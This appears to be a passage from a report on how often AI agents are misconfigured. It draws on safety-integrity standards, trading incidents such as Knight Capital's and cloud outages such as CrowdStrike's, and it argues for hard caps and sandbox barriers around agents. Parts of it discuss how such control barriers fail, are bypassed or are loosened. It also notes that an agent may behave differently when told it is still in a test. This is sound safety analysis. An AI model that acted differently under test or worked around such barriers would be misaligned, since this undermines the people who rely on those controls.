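| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probability column is for safety functions that must act about once a year or less. The tank's shut-off, at exactly 1 in 100, is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen picks the stricter level. The hourly column is for functions that must act more often or work continuously as part of normal operation. Many railway signalling functions run this way at SIL 4, a level that some other industries consider unrealistic.

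Choosing the wrong column can make a poor safeguard look good. Suppose a filter blocks bulk deletions by an agent and misses one attempt in 1,000. Under the probability column, it would qualify as SIL 2. But if the agent attempts ten a day, the filter lets through between three and four a year, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is about forty times the maximum rate for SIL 1. Agents act often, so the hourly column will usually be the right one for their safeguards.

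The table also limits how low a failure rate designers may target for a single safety system. In the 2025 voting draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the limits are 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, which the committee considers the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present.

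### Worn parts and human mistakes

In practice, the calculation behind the figures in the table mostly covers random hardware failures, although the figures look like predictions of how often a safety function will fail for any reason. For example, a pressure sensor's electronics wear out, and an engineer can estimate how quickly from records of similar sensors. Misconfigurations, such as entering the wrong pressure, are systematic failures, and replacing the sensor does not fix them.

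IEC states in the draft that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard therefore prescribes working methods. For example, designers must document each step of development, and the documentation must be more effective at SIL 4 than at SIL 1. For software at SIL 3 and SIL 4, the standard highly recommends automated checks of error-prone code. A company that meets all the requirements may claim that its safety function achieves the target failure rate.

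That claim rests on a convention. Lundteigen explains that the prescribed methods are meant to keep the effect of systematic failures negligible compared with the target. The convention is reasonable in that it requires more care where a failure would do more harm. But a company can follow every method without measuring how often its staff make mistakes.

The standard also does not rely solely on the hardware calculations. In the tank example, one sensor might be enough according to the calculations, but the rules still require two because the sensor is a complex device and too few of its failures are safe or detected. Lundteigen compares such rules to brake pads that protect against over-optimistic failure data.

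### Why a certificate gives no misconfiguration rate

Independent companies such as the German TÜV firms can certify that a manufacturer's product meets the standard's requirements up to a certain SIL. According to Fowler, however, the standard specifies that a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component". It belongs to a safety function in a particular installation. A plant that sets up certified parts wrongly can still end up with a poor safety function.

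An invented case shows how much this can matter. The shut-off on a certain type of tank has a calculated failure probability of 0.005, which is within SIL 2. On one tank in 50, somebody has typed in too high a trip pressure, so the valve closes too late. Across all the tanks, the probability that the shut-off fails when needed is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005 ≈ 0.025

This is five times the calculated figure and meets only SIL 1. Better sensors would barely reduce it, because the wrong setting causes four-fifths of the failures.

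The standard has a separate rating, called systematic capability, for protection against systematic failures. It expresses confidence in a component only when people use it according to its safety manual, so it assumes a correct set-up. IEC (2026) lists a clearer distinction between this rating and the required SIL among the changes in the third edition. Neither rating gives the share of installations with wrong settings. A plant could work out part of that share from its own records, since the follow-up procedure Lundteigen describes classifies each failure as random or systematic.

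### How standards treat settings and data

Functional-safety standards govern configuration settings through rules about who may change them and how. According to Lundteigen, safety software must typically password-protect and log configuration changes, and only authorised staff may alter safety parameters. Engineers who change a trip pressure may have to return to the original hazard analysis. The programming tool for one controller made by ABB checks the engineer's work against rules that depend on the SIL. Some violations trigger a warning for the engineer to acknowledge, and others prevent the program from loading.

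The current edition of the machinery standard IEC 62061 also expands the requirements on "parametrization", the setting of a device's adjustable values (IEC, 2026). A deployer could apply such controls directly to agents. For instance, the clinic's set-up page could require a second person's approval before giving a bot access to every doctor's calendar.

Aviation once went further and put numbers on wrong data. Annex 15 to the Chicago Convention contains the rules of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, for the information that pilots and navigation systems rely on. It sorts data by how likely a corrupted value is to put an aircraft at severe risk. Older editions also gave each class a numerical integrity level:

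| Class | Former integrity level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | Boundary of a flight information region, a large block of airspace |
| Essential | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | Position of a radio beacon on an air route |
| Critical | 10⁻⁸ (1 in 100 million) | Position of a runway threshold |

These figures are the nearest precedent for a numerical limit on misconfiguration, but they did not cover values that were wrong from the start. Annex 15 defined integrity as assurance that a value had not been lost or altered since its origin or last authorised change. If a surveyor measured the runway wrongly and the wrong figure reached every cockpit unaltered, it still met this definition. The clinic's office manager made the same kind of mistake by choosing the wrong permission at the start.

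The numbers were most meaningful for errors in storage and transmission. A 32-bit checksum, a short code calculated from the data, misses a random corruption about once in four billion cases. No similar calculation exists for a clerk who copies a coordinate from the wrong line. During the 2010s ICAO dropped the numbers and kept the three classes. It now requires procedures that avoid corruption of routine data, and stronger assurance for essential and critical data. Critical data also need extra processes to address any weak points found in a thorough analysis of the whole system.

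So aviation settled on much the same approach as IEC 61508, in which the potential harm determines how much care people must take. A regulator of agents could sort settings the same way, classing an agent's display language as routine and its permission to delete as critical. This would focus checking where it is most useful, but it would not produce an error rate.

### AI in safety functions

Lundteigen reads the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, as not permitting AI in safety functions. One reason is that the standard calls for a correct specification, but training data specify an AI system only implicitly. It also calls for designs that behave predictably and are simple enough to verify fully, but reviewers cannot check a trained model line by line.

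ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a technical report with the number TR 5469, describes possible ways forward. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, point out that it is informative only, so nobody can certify a product against it. In the report, ISO/IEC sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose values engineers chose by hand.
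- Class II is AI that existing standards cover only in part, where additional methods can fill the gap.
- Class III is AI for which no known methods can reduce the risk sufficiently.

The report places deep-learning models in Class II or Class III. A large language model that plans an agent's actions probably belongs in Class III, because nobody can fully specify its task or trace its decisions.

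The permitted use also depends on how the AI relates to the safety system. At Level A, the AI is part of the running system, and at Level B, developers use it only to build that system. At Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can still affect it, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At Level D, isolation such as a sandbox prevents the AI from affecting the safety function. For Class III technology, ISO/IEC found an acceptable approach only at Level D.

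A calendar bot with a conventional cap on its changes would at first seem to be at Level C, since a wrong setting can make it hit the cap far more often. The deployer could argue for Level D if the bot cannot change the cap and the cap works equally well however often the bot hits it.

The report also notes that statistical testing of AI cannot give a hard upper bound on the error rate, although it can give a confidence interval if the test data are similar enough to real use. Misconfiguration can break that condition. An agent that performed well on a test copy of the appointment book may behave differently when somebody connects it to the live one but tells it that it is still in a test.

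A three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow the report. The parts will cover requirements, guidance and examples, and ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The scope planned in the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, Britain's standards body, includes conventional safety functions that protect against a system that uses AI. In April 2026 ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the examples part.

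The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to TS 22440 if the final text follows the 2025 draft. The draft applies IEC 61508 to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with TS 22440. It provides no way to apply the standard to Class III software, though the hardware that runs such software can have a safety integrity level (SIL).

IEC closed the votes on the general requirements and the hardware part on 13 November 2026. The software part reached the final-draft stage in June. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force.

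### A SIL for the agent or for the barrier

Supporters of a SIL for AI can point out that engineers once distrusted programmable controllers, and that IEC 61508 turned their objections into requirements that manufacturers learned to meet. AI may also detect dangers that no simple rule can describe, such as a polite message that would trick a patient into revealing her address. If regulators never credit AI with risk reduction, deployers will have less reason to develop such protection.

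These arguments apply to AI that performs a safety function and do not support a SIL for the agent that does the ordinary work. In the tank example, that agent corresponds to the day-to-day control system. When Lundteigen calculates the combined effect of the safeguards, the control system is credited with reducing accident frequency by a factor of ten at most, because a stronger claim would require engineering it as a safety function. It gets no credit if it caused the problem. This is usually the case for a misconfigured agent, because the agent itself takes the dangerous action.

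The alternative is to assign the SIL to a conventional barrier around the agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes neural guardrails, in which a second model judges the agent's actions, from symbolic guardrails, which enforce explicit rules. It favours symbolic guardrails as a practical way to provide guarantees in risk-averse businesses.

Under the harm limit for the 20 clinics, the bots could make 100 or more patients lose their appointments on the same day at most once in 50 years. Suppose the barrier is a separate program that counts the bots' cancellations and blocks every one after the 99th in a day. To be safe, the engineer assumes that the bots would exceed 99 cancellations as soon as this counter failed. The counter may then fail dangerously at most once in 50 years, or 438,000 hours. That is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, in the range of SIL 1. SIL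 1 allows as many as one failure in about 11 years, so the deployer has to specify the failure rate as well as the level.

This calculation can be done without the bots' misconfiguration rate, which nobody knows, but it assumes that the counter is set up correctly. If somebody types 999 instead of 99, the barrier itself has a systematic failure, and no SIL gives the probability of that. Still, two people can check one number that rarely changes far more easily than they can check every instruction and permission of 20 bots.

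Barriers can also cause harm. Fowler stresses that a safety function that operates at the wrong time creates a new risk. If a burst pipe closes a clinic and the bot has to cancel 300 appointments, the counter will block 201 of the cancellations, and those patients will travel for nothing unless a person steps in. ISO/IEC also warns that simple limits can restrict an AI system so much that its benefit disappears.

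The more serious difficulty is that many harmful actions look like harmless ones. Shielding, in which software corrects an agent's action before it can break a safety rule, depends on knowing how the surroundings will respond to each action. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that this knowledge is missing where language-model agents work. A counter doesn't need this knowledge, but a count can't show whether the doctor wanted a particular appointment cancelled.

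The other half of the clinics' limit depends on that. It capped each patient's chance of missing an operation because of a bot's mistake at 1 in 10,000 per year, and a single wrong cancellation is enough to make a patient miss one. The deployer can add a second model to look for suspicious cancellations, but under the current standards the deployer should not rely on that model to meet the limit. It could require a receptionist to confirm every cancelled operation, which would add a barrier that fails at the receptionist's error rate. Otherwise, the deployer has to show that staff rarely misconfigure the bots or that misconfigured bots rarely cancel the wrong operation, and a SIL gives neither rate.

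## Configuration errors in automated trading

Stock markets are a natural place to look for a measured misconfiguration rate. Trading firms run software that can send hundreds of orders a second without anyone approving each one, and regulators investigate the worst failures in detail. Most of these programs follow fixed rules, but people can misconfigure them in much the same ways as agents that use language models. A mistake can change prices for investors who have never dealt with the firm.

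### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares uncontrollably for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled its charges against the firm.

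The fault began with Power Peg, an old function in Knight's order router. The router filled each customer's order, called the parent, by sending smaller child orders to the exchanges. Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders when the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop sending child orders once the parent was complete.

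In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to open on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

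When the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares it had already traded. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the other seven servers, and the flag then activated Power Peg on those too. The 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

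Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

The broken counter was a software defect that did no harm for seven years. The missed server was a misconfiguration, because its software differed from what Knight intended. Both were necessary to start the runaway trading, and it continued because no working limit stopped it. Knight booked the unwanted trades to an account with a $2 million limit, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If they grew evenly, they passed $2 million within the first second, and even a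 working cap of $200 million would have stopped the trading in about a minute and a half.

Senior staff saw trades building up in the account when the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades building up came from.

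Knight's trades affected the prices other investors got. In 75 stocks, its trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of these, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half the trading. The SEC found that some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones, but it did not quantify either effect.

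Outsiders' net loss would be a poor measure of the harm. Much of Knight's loss presumably became profit for the traders on the other side, so outsiders as a group may have gained, but that does not help someone who bought a stock at the top of a 10% jump. A harm limit for markets would have to count the losers' losses without subtracting the winners' gains.

Knight had suffered a smaller accident ten months earlier. It used test data for a weekend disaster rehearsal in October 2011, and on Monday morning one trading desk's system was still using that data to generate price quotes. This cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. An AI agent would be misconfigured in the same way if it acted on the real world using test inputs. Knight's response included adding a check of the test data to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only a repeat of that exact problem, without considering whether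 its other systems could also send wrong orders.

### A setting at Goldman Sachs and an input at Citigroup

On 20 August 2013, a software configuration error caused Goldman Sachs to send about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour (SEC, 2015). The firm had introduced software to match its own orders for options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, with those of its clients. Orders that should have waited for a match went out as live orders priced at $1. About 1.5 million contracts were traded within minutes of the opening, according to Reuters' *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 options trading incident*.

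Goldman had limits, but they failed. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Goldman Sachs Neither Admits Nor Denies, to Pay $7 Million* reports the SEC's allegations that the firm's price checks were unreasonably wide before the market opened, and that checks like those it used during the day would have caught thousands of the $1 orders. The SEC also alleged that Goldman had circuit breakers to cut off outgoing orders when there were too many at once, but an employee lifted several of them that morning. A block that one employee can lift in a hurry offers much weaker protection than a hard limit.

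On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of index units, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The trader made the first mistake by typing 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

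The trader checked the total in a field that depended on an outside price feed, which was unavailable. The software used −1 in place of the missing price, so the field displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected apart from the sign. A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 concerned hard blocks, which no trader could override. The rest were soft, and the trader overrode them all at once.

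The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order, and further controls stopped or suspended much of the rest. The trading program was also designed to spread its sales over the day. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after selling began. The safeguards and the slow pace kept 99.7% of the order out of the market, but the amount sold was still 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says the fall coincided with Citigroup's sales, but does not estimate how much of it Citigroup caused.

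A hard block on the total value of a basket would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the firm had never introduced it in London. Another control, which suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far, was too loose. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. The setting was reasonable when staff chose it but became wrong as the market calmed down. A misconfiguration rate per change would not capture this kind of error, because the setting became wrong without being changed.

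The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup's other British regulator, describes an earlier failure at the firm. In January 2021 Citigroup's technology team switched off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A software bug meant that this also switched off the check for duplicate orders. The mistake had no effect until May, when the router began sending orders for a single stock at about 600 per second. It generated 1,066,493 orders before staff stopped it. The exchange discovered the problem, which Citigroup's monitoring teams had missed because their alarm relied on the disabled check.

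| Incident | First cause | Limit that was missing or too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Knight, October 2011 | Connection: live system still using test data | No check for stale data |
| Knight, August 2012 | Set-up: one server without the new code | No automatic cap on the firm's positions |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2013 | Setting: configuration error in new software | Wide price checks; circuit breakers lifted by an employee |
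| Citigroup, May 2021 | Setting: change that disabled more checks than intended | Duplicate-order check switched off |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | Input: value typed into the wrong field | No hard block on a basket's total value |

The initial causes have little in common, so eliminating any one of them would still have left a firm exposed to the others. The right-hand column is more uniform because, in most of these cases, a simple check on outgoing orders could have contained the damage even if nobody had foreseen the specific mistake.

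### What is known about frequency

Public records of trading incidents rarely include the number of deployments, changes or orders that went well, so most misconfiguration rates in trading cannot be calculated. At Knight, one of eight servers (12.5%) was misconfigured, but that figure describes a single installation and does not help to predict the next one. The SEC's order does not give the number of earlier installations that Knight completed correctly.

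Enforcement cases cannot replace a count of configuration errors. The SEC's case against Knight was its first under a rule adopted in 2010. The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2024 fine against Citigroup was the regulator's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised on the case. Regulators bring such cases after spectacular failures, so two decades of cases would mostly reflect how regulators choose their targets.

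*How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, draws on interviews with more than 30 people at exchanges, trading firms, technology vendors and clearing firms, which guarantee their customers' trades. Every exchange, two-thirds of the firms that trade with their own money, and two of the four clearing firms had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. The researchers had expected fewer, and found no clear pattern in the causes.

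These proportions show that such failures were common, but they do not determine a rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the trading firms had each been in business for five years and that incidents strike all of them at random at the same average rate. If a third of the firms have had none, the average number per firm, *m*, satisfies

e⁻ᵐ = 1/3

so *m* is about 1.1, or one incident per firm every four and a half years. If each firm changed its software 50 times a year, roughly one change in 230 went badly wrong. If each made 1,000 changes a year, it was one in 4,500. The interviews fit both figures, and would fit others if the firms were older or younger.

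Some failures probably also went undetected. One exchange told the researchers that it could detect an algorithm that moved prices sharply, but not one that slowly built up an unwanted position. At one trading firm, two algorithms had gone out of control, the second because somebody introduced a bug while fixing the first. Knight's staff likewise spread the fault while trying to repair it. Any future count should separate emergency changes from planned ones, since people make emergency changes under pressure and with little testing.

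The SEC receives more systematic data about exchanges. Its Regulation SCI requires exchanges, clearing agencies and other central bodies to notify it of system failures, intrusions and breaches of its rules. For minor events, the bodies keep a record and summarise the disruptions and intrusions each quarter. The SEC's *Reg. SCI and Form SCI Supporting Statement 2024* (2024) puts the number of bodies at 48. In a 2023 proposal, the SEC used a baseline of five non-minor events per body per year, which would make about 240 a year in total.

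That baseline is an estimate of paperwork, not a count of failures. It also covers more than misconfigurations and excludes firms such as Knight that trade on the exchanges. Still, the same bodies must report their material system changes every quarter, so the SEC could calculate a rate by dividing the number of failures that followed a change by the number of changes. Comparisons between exchanges would be unreliable because each body writes its own criteria for which changes are material.

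Citigroup's internal records, quoted in a Prudential Regulation Authority notice, come closest to a measured rate of configuration errors. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed one system's order-size limit about 985 times, or about 70 times a month, without the approval that the firm's policy required. They did not know they needed it. But an unapproved change is not necessarily an error, and only 31 of these changes raised the limit. The notice also does not give the number of approved changes, so the share of changes that broke the policy is unknown.

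In 2018 the firm's auditors tested 19 controls in the business that later sold the mistaken basket, and judged four of them badly designed. In November 2020 they tested 31 controls there and rated 61% of them effective, so about 12 were not. The auditors did not necessarily test the same controls both times, and an ineffective control may still stop some errors. But if roughly a third of a firm's controls do not work properly, multiplying their nominal failure rates together does not give a reliable estimate of the chance that all of them fail.

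Citigroup's weak trading controls may not have been unusual. In August 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to the firms it regulates about weaknesses in trading controls that it had seen across the market, and about the industry's lack of progress in fixing them. When the regulator asked each firm to assess itself, Citigroup found weaknesses on all 11 issues in the letter and listed 59 remedies. It made the mistaken basket trade 13 months after submitting this assessment.

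### Rules that cap orders and leave the error rate open

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also be reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders, which are recognisable because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate another order. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. A broker can make any number of configuration errors without breaking the rule, as long as it has reasonable controls to keep them from reaching the market.

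The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, is more detailed. Firms must test their algorithms away from the live market before using them. They must cap the price, value and size of orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. They also need a "kill" function to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. Britain similarly requires "appropriate trading thresholds and limits", which was one of the rules Citigroup broke. The EU, Britain and the SEC do not say how often an algorithm may be misconfigured.

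Regulation SCI, which covers exchanges and similar bodies, deals with mistakes more directly. It calls for internal controls over system changes and for testing every change before it goes live. It also sets a numerical target for recovery, requiring plans for a wide-scale disruption to aim to have critical systems working again within two hours. The SEC accepts that no regulation can completely eliminate system failures, but it does not set a permitted number of them.

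### Why regulators chose caps

The lack of data is one likely reason, since a regulator that cannot measure the misconfiguration rate would have trouble enforcing a limit on it. It can inspect a cap on any day, including a firm's first day of trading. The SEC found that Knight had been in breach since at least July 2011, more than a year before the morning it lost $460 million. Under a limit on major accidents, Knight might have looked compliant until that loss.

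The size of the losses is a better reason. At high speed, as both the SEC and the FCA point out, an otherwise manageable error can become an extreme event. An invented firm shows how this affects the choice between a rate and a cap. It makes one configuration error a year on average. In 99 cases out of 100 the error costs $10,000, and in the remaining case the software runs away and loses $500 million. The expected yearly loss is

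0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $500,000,000 ≈ $5 million

Halving the error rate would save half of this. A cap that stops any runaway at $2 million would reduce the expected loss to

0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $2,000,000 ≈ $30,000

Without a cap, the firm would have to make its errors nearly 170 times rarer to achieve the same result. It would also have to prove that it had done so, which is hard when errors already occur only once a year.

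Daniel Hawke, head of the SEC's market abuse unit, said in the announcement of the Knight case (SEC, 2013) that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. The Chicago researchers list four measures that might have contained Knight's loss: a limit on the number of orders in a given period, a kill switch, a cap on the position the firm could build up in a day, and a cap on the money it could lose. All four would work the same way whether the cause was a missed server, a typing error or a bug.

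### What caps leave uncontrolled

Caps can also be misconfigured. If the invented firm's cap fails one time in 100, the expected loss rises from $30,000 to about $80,000, mostly from runaways that the cap misses. The firm therefore still needs to know an error rate, but only for one small component instead of all its trading software. At Citigroup, one cap was missing in London, staff had loosened another and forgotten it, and the technology team had accidentally disabled a third. The market access rule addresses such failures through annual reviews, but Knight's reviews were superficial. In its first assessment, staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned.

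A firm also chooses its own caps, possibly for reasons that have little to do with other people's losses. A capital threshold reflects what the firm can afford to lose. After the basket trade, Citigroup set a hard block in London at $4 billion, almost three times the amount it had sold while European shares fell by 4%. The new block would cancel another order for $444 billion, but not a mistaken order for $3 billion. For protection against an order of that size, other investors depend on the firm's tighter limits on single stocks and price movements. A regulator who started from a limit on harm would set the cap below the largest sale the market can absorb in a few minutes.

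Small errors can stay under any cap. Suppose a broker's wrong setting costs each of 100,000 customers $3 a month. Every order passes the price and size checks because none is unusual, but the customers lose $3.6 million in a year. A limit on the error rate, or on the total loss to customers, would cover this case. Caps on individual firms also do not limit the combined trading of many firms. The Chicago researchers found that sometimes nobody, including the exchange, could see a trading firm's whole position across markets, let alone the combined position of several firms that had made the same mistake.

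The strongest pressure to loosen a cap comes from the people it inconveniences. Checks take time, and in the Chicago interviews, most trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to trade faster. Limits also block good orders on busy days, which is why Citigroup's staff loosened theirs in March 2020. A firm that loosens its caps can trade faster while others share the risk, so firms will tend to set caps too loosely for the same reason that they tolerate too many errors. A regulator can counter this by requiring that a second person approve any increase and that temporary increases have an expiry date. An expiry date would have automatically restored Citigroup's 5% threshold.

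Relying on caps also means that firms do not have to measure how often they misconfigure their software. As a result, the industry has published almost nothing that would show whether its practices are improving or which of them work. A regulator could collect figures on misconfiguration without setting a limit, as the SEC already does for exchanges.

For AI agents, the approach works best when software can check every potentially harmful action at a single point. Every trading order has a price and a quantity, and the firm's software can check both just before the order leaves. A purchasing agent's payments can be checked the same way, so a spending ceiling is an obvious hard limit. Trading mistakes can also be partly reversed, as when exchanges cancelled or repriced many of Goldman's trades. A cap on volume protects the clinics' patients less, because a single wrong cancellation can make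 a patient miss an operation.

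## Configuration errors in cloud services, medical pumps and rockets

Trading firms publish almost nothing about how often they misconfigure their software. Cloud companies publish detailed accounts of their worst failures but seldom say how many changes went well. Hospitals offer better evidence because auditors have compared infusion pump settings with doctors' prescriptions and counted both the correct and incorrect settings.

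### What Google's outage figures measure

After an outage, Google's engineers write a postmortem, a report on what triggered it and why. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers a sample of thousands of these reports from 2010 to 2017. Releases of new code triggered 37% of the outages, and releases of new configuration 31%. The next most common trigger was changes in users' behaviour, at 9%, and hardware accounted for 2%.

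It is easy to misread the 31% as the proportion of configurations that are wrong. It is a share of outages, and turning it into a rate takes two numbers that Google does not give:

outages per configuration release = (0.31 × outages) / configuration releases

Suppose a company has 100 outages a year, of which configuration releases cause 31 and code releases cause 37, the same proportions as at Google. If it makes 100,000 configuration releases and 1,000 code releases a year, 0.031% of configuration releases and 3.7% of code releases cause an outage. Each code release would then be about 120 times as likely to cause an outage, even though the two types cause similar numbers of outages overall.

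A share can also change while the error rate stays the same. If the company eliminated every outage caused by code, the same 31 configuration outages would make up 49% of the remaining 63. A regulator who watched only the share would think configuration management had got worse.

Even the number of outages per release doesn't measure the misconfiguration rate, because many wrong settings never cause an outage. For example, a calendar bot mistakenly given access to every doctor's calendar still runs normally.

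Google also classifies root causes separately from triggers. Software problems are the most common root cause at 41%, followed by failures in the development process at 20%, and configuration is not among the top five. This suggests that a new setting often exposes an existing weakness.

The shares differ in other collections of outages. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre failures, attributed 23% of major outages in 2024 to IT and network problems, according to CBINEWS's *云服务中断成因正在发生变化，从电力故障转向配置和运营管理* (2026). The institute linked the growth in this category to misconfiguration and poorly managed changes, but power failures remained the leading cause. Google's figures cover one company with unusually good hardware redundancy, and neither share predicts another operator's.

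### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs a "sensor" on customers' computers that looks for signs of attack. The company updates the sensor's code through ordinary software releases. Between releases, it sends out small files of patterns to look for, which it describes as configuration data, not code. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed millions of Windows computers.

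CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing input value. In February the company had released a sensor that could use a new type of pattern. The pattern type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. During testing, the 21st field always held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The July file required a specific match in that field. When the sensor tried to read a 21st value, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

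A checking program had approved the file. It used the same definition as the people who wrote the pattern, in which the sensor would supply 21 values. A check based on the same assumptions as the thing it checks can miss errors in those assumptions.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file affected 8.5 million devices. Withdrawing it did not repair computers that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to come back online.

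CrowdStrike had treated code more cautiously than configuration. It released new sensor software to its own staff first, then to early adopters, and then to other customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released pattern files without these stages, and customers could not delay them. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited for crash reports, it might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company has since started releasing these files in stages.

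As with the clinics' bots, the rate depends on the unit. CrowdStrike had released four sets of patterns of the new type before July and released two more that day, one of which was faulty. That is one failure in six releases, or 17%, but six are far too few for a reliable estimate. The same mistake affected less than 1% of all Windows computers. Microsoft attributed the broad economic and social effects, which neither percentage measures, to the kinds of enterprises that use CrowdStrike.

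Before the July release, CrowdStrike had gained some confidence from four earlier successful releases. These were weak evidence because all four had a wildcard in the 21st field, and even a thousand more like them would not have exposed the fault.

Whether to count the file as a misconfiguration is debatable. The missing value was a defect in the sensor's code, and the file was valid according to the written definition. But CrowdStrike stopped the crashes from spreading by withdrawing the file, and nobody there would have wanted to send it if they had known what the sensor supplied. The file counts under the "should have intended" test, but an operator that reported only departures from its written definitions would leave it out.

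### Azure Front Door, October 2025

Microsoft released configurations for Azure Front Door in stages, but a faulty one still got through. The service runs at more than 200 locations around the world and directs internet users to its customers' websites and applications, as well as to many of Microsoft's own. When a customer changes a setting, the service translates it into internal data and sends the data to every location.

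At the time, this took 5 to 10 minutes. The servers had to pass health checks at each stage before the rollout could continue. After each completed rollout, the system saved the new configuration as the "last known good" copy for use in emergencies.

Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain how these safeguards failed on 29 October 2025. A sequence of configuration changes, handled by two versions of Microsoft's software, produced data that the servers could not process safely. The servers loaded the data and passed every check, but crashed later while cleaning up old settings in the background. By then the bad data had reached every site and replaced the last known good copy.

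The crash cut connections to every application on the service. A restarting server had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about four and a half hours. InfoQ (2025) reported that the disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites.

The staged rollout and the backup copy both depended on the same health checks, so a single fault that appeared after the checks had finished could defeat both barriers. A deployer who tests an agent for ten minutes before connecting it to live systems takes the same risk, since the agent may not use a wrong permission until the following week.

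Three weeks earlier, on 9 October, one of Microsoft's barriers had blocked a similar piece of bad data, but engineers then bypassed the barrier when they tried to clean up the data by hand. The resulting failures affected availability mainly in Africa (about 16%) and Europe (about 6%). Microsoft now sends clean-up work through the same checks as any other change.

Microsoft also blocked configuration changes for about a week after the second outage while it added safeguards. Servers now finish processing new settings before the check, so that each stage can detect bad data within ten seconds. Microsoft slowed the global rollout to about 45 minutes but planned to speed it up again after adding more protection. The slower rollout also delays the configuration changes that customers make to block attacks and fix their own mistakes.

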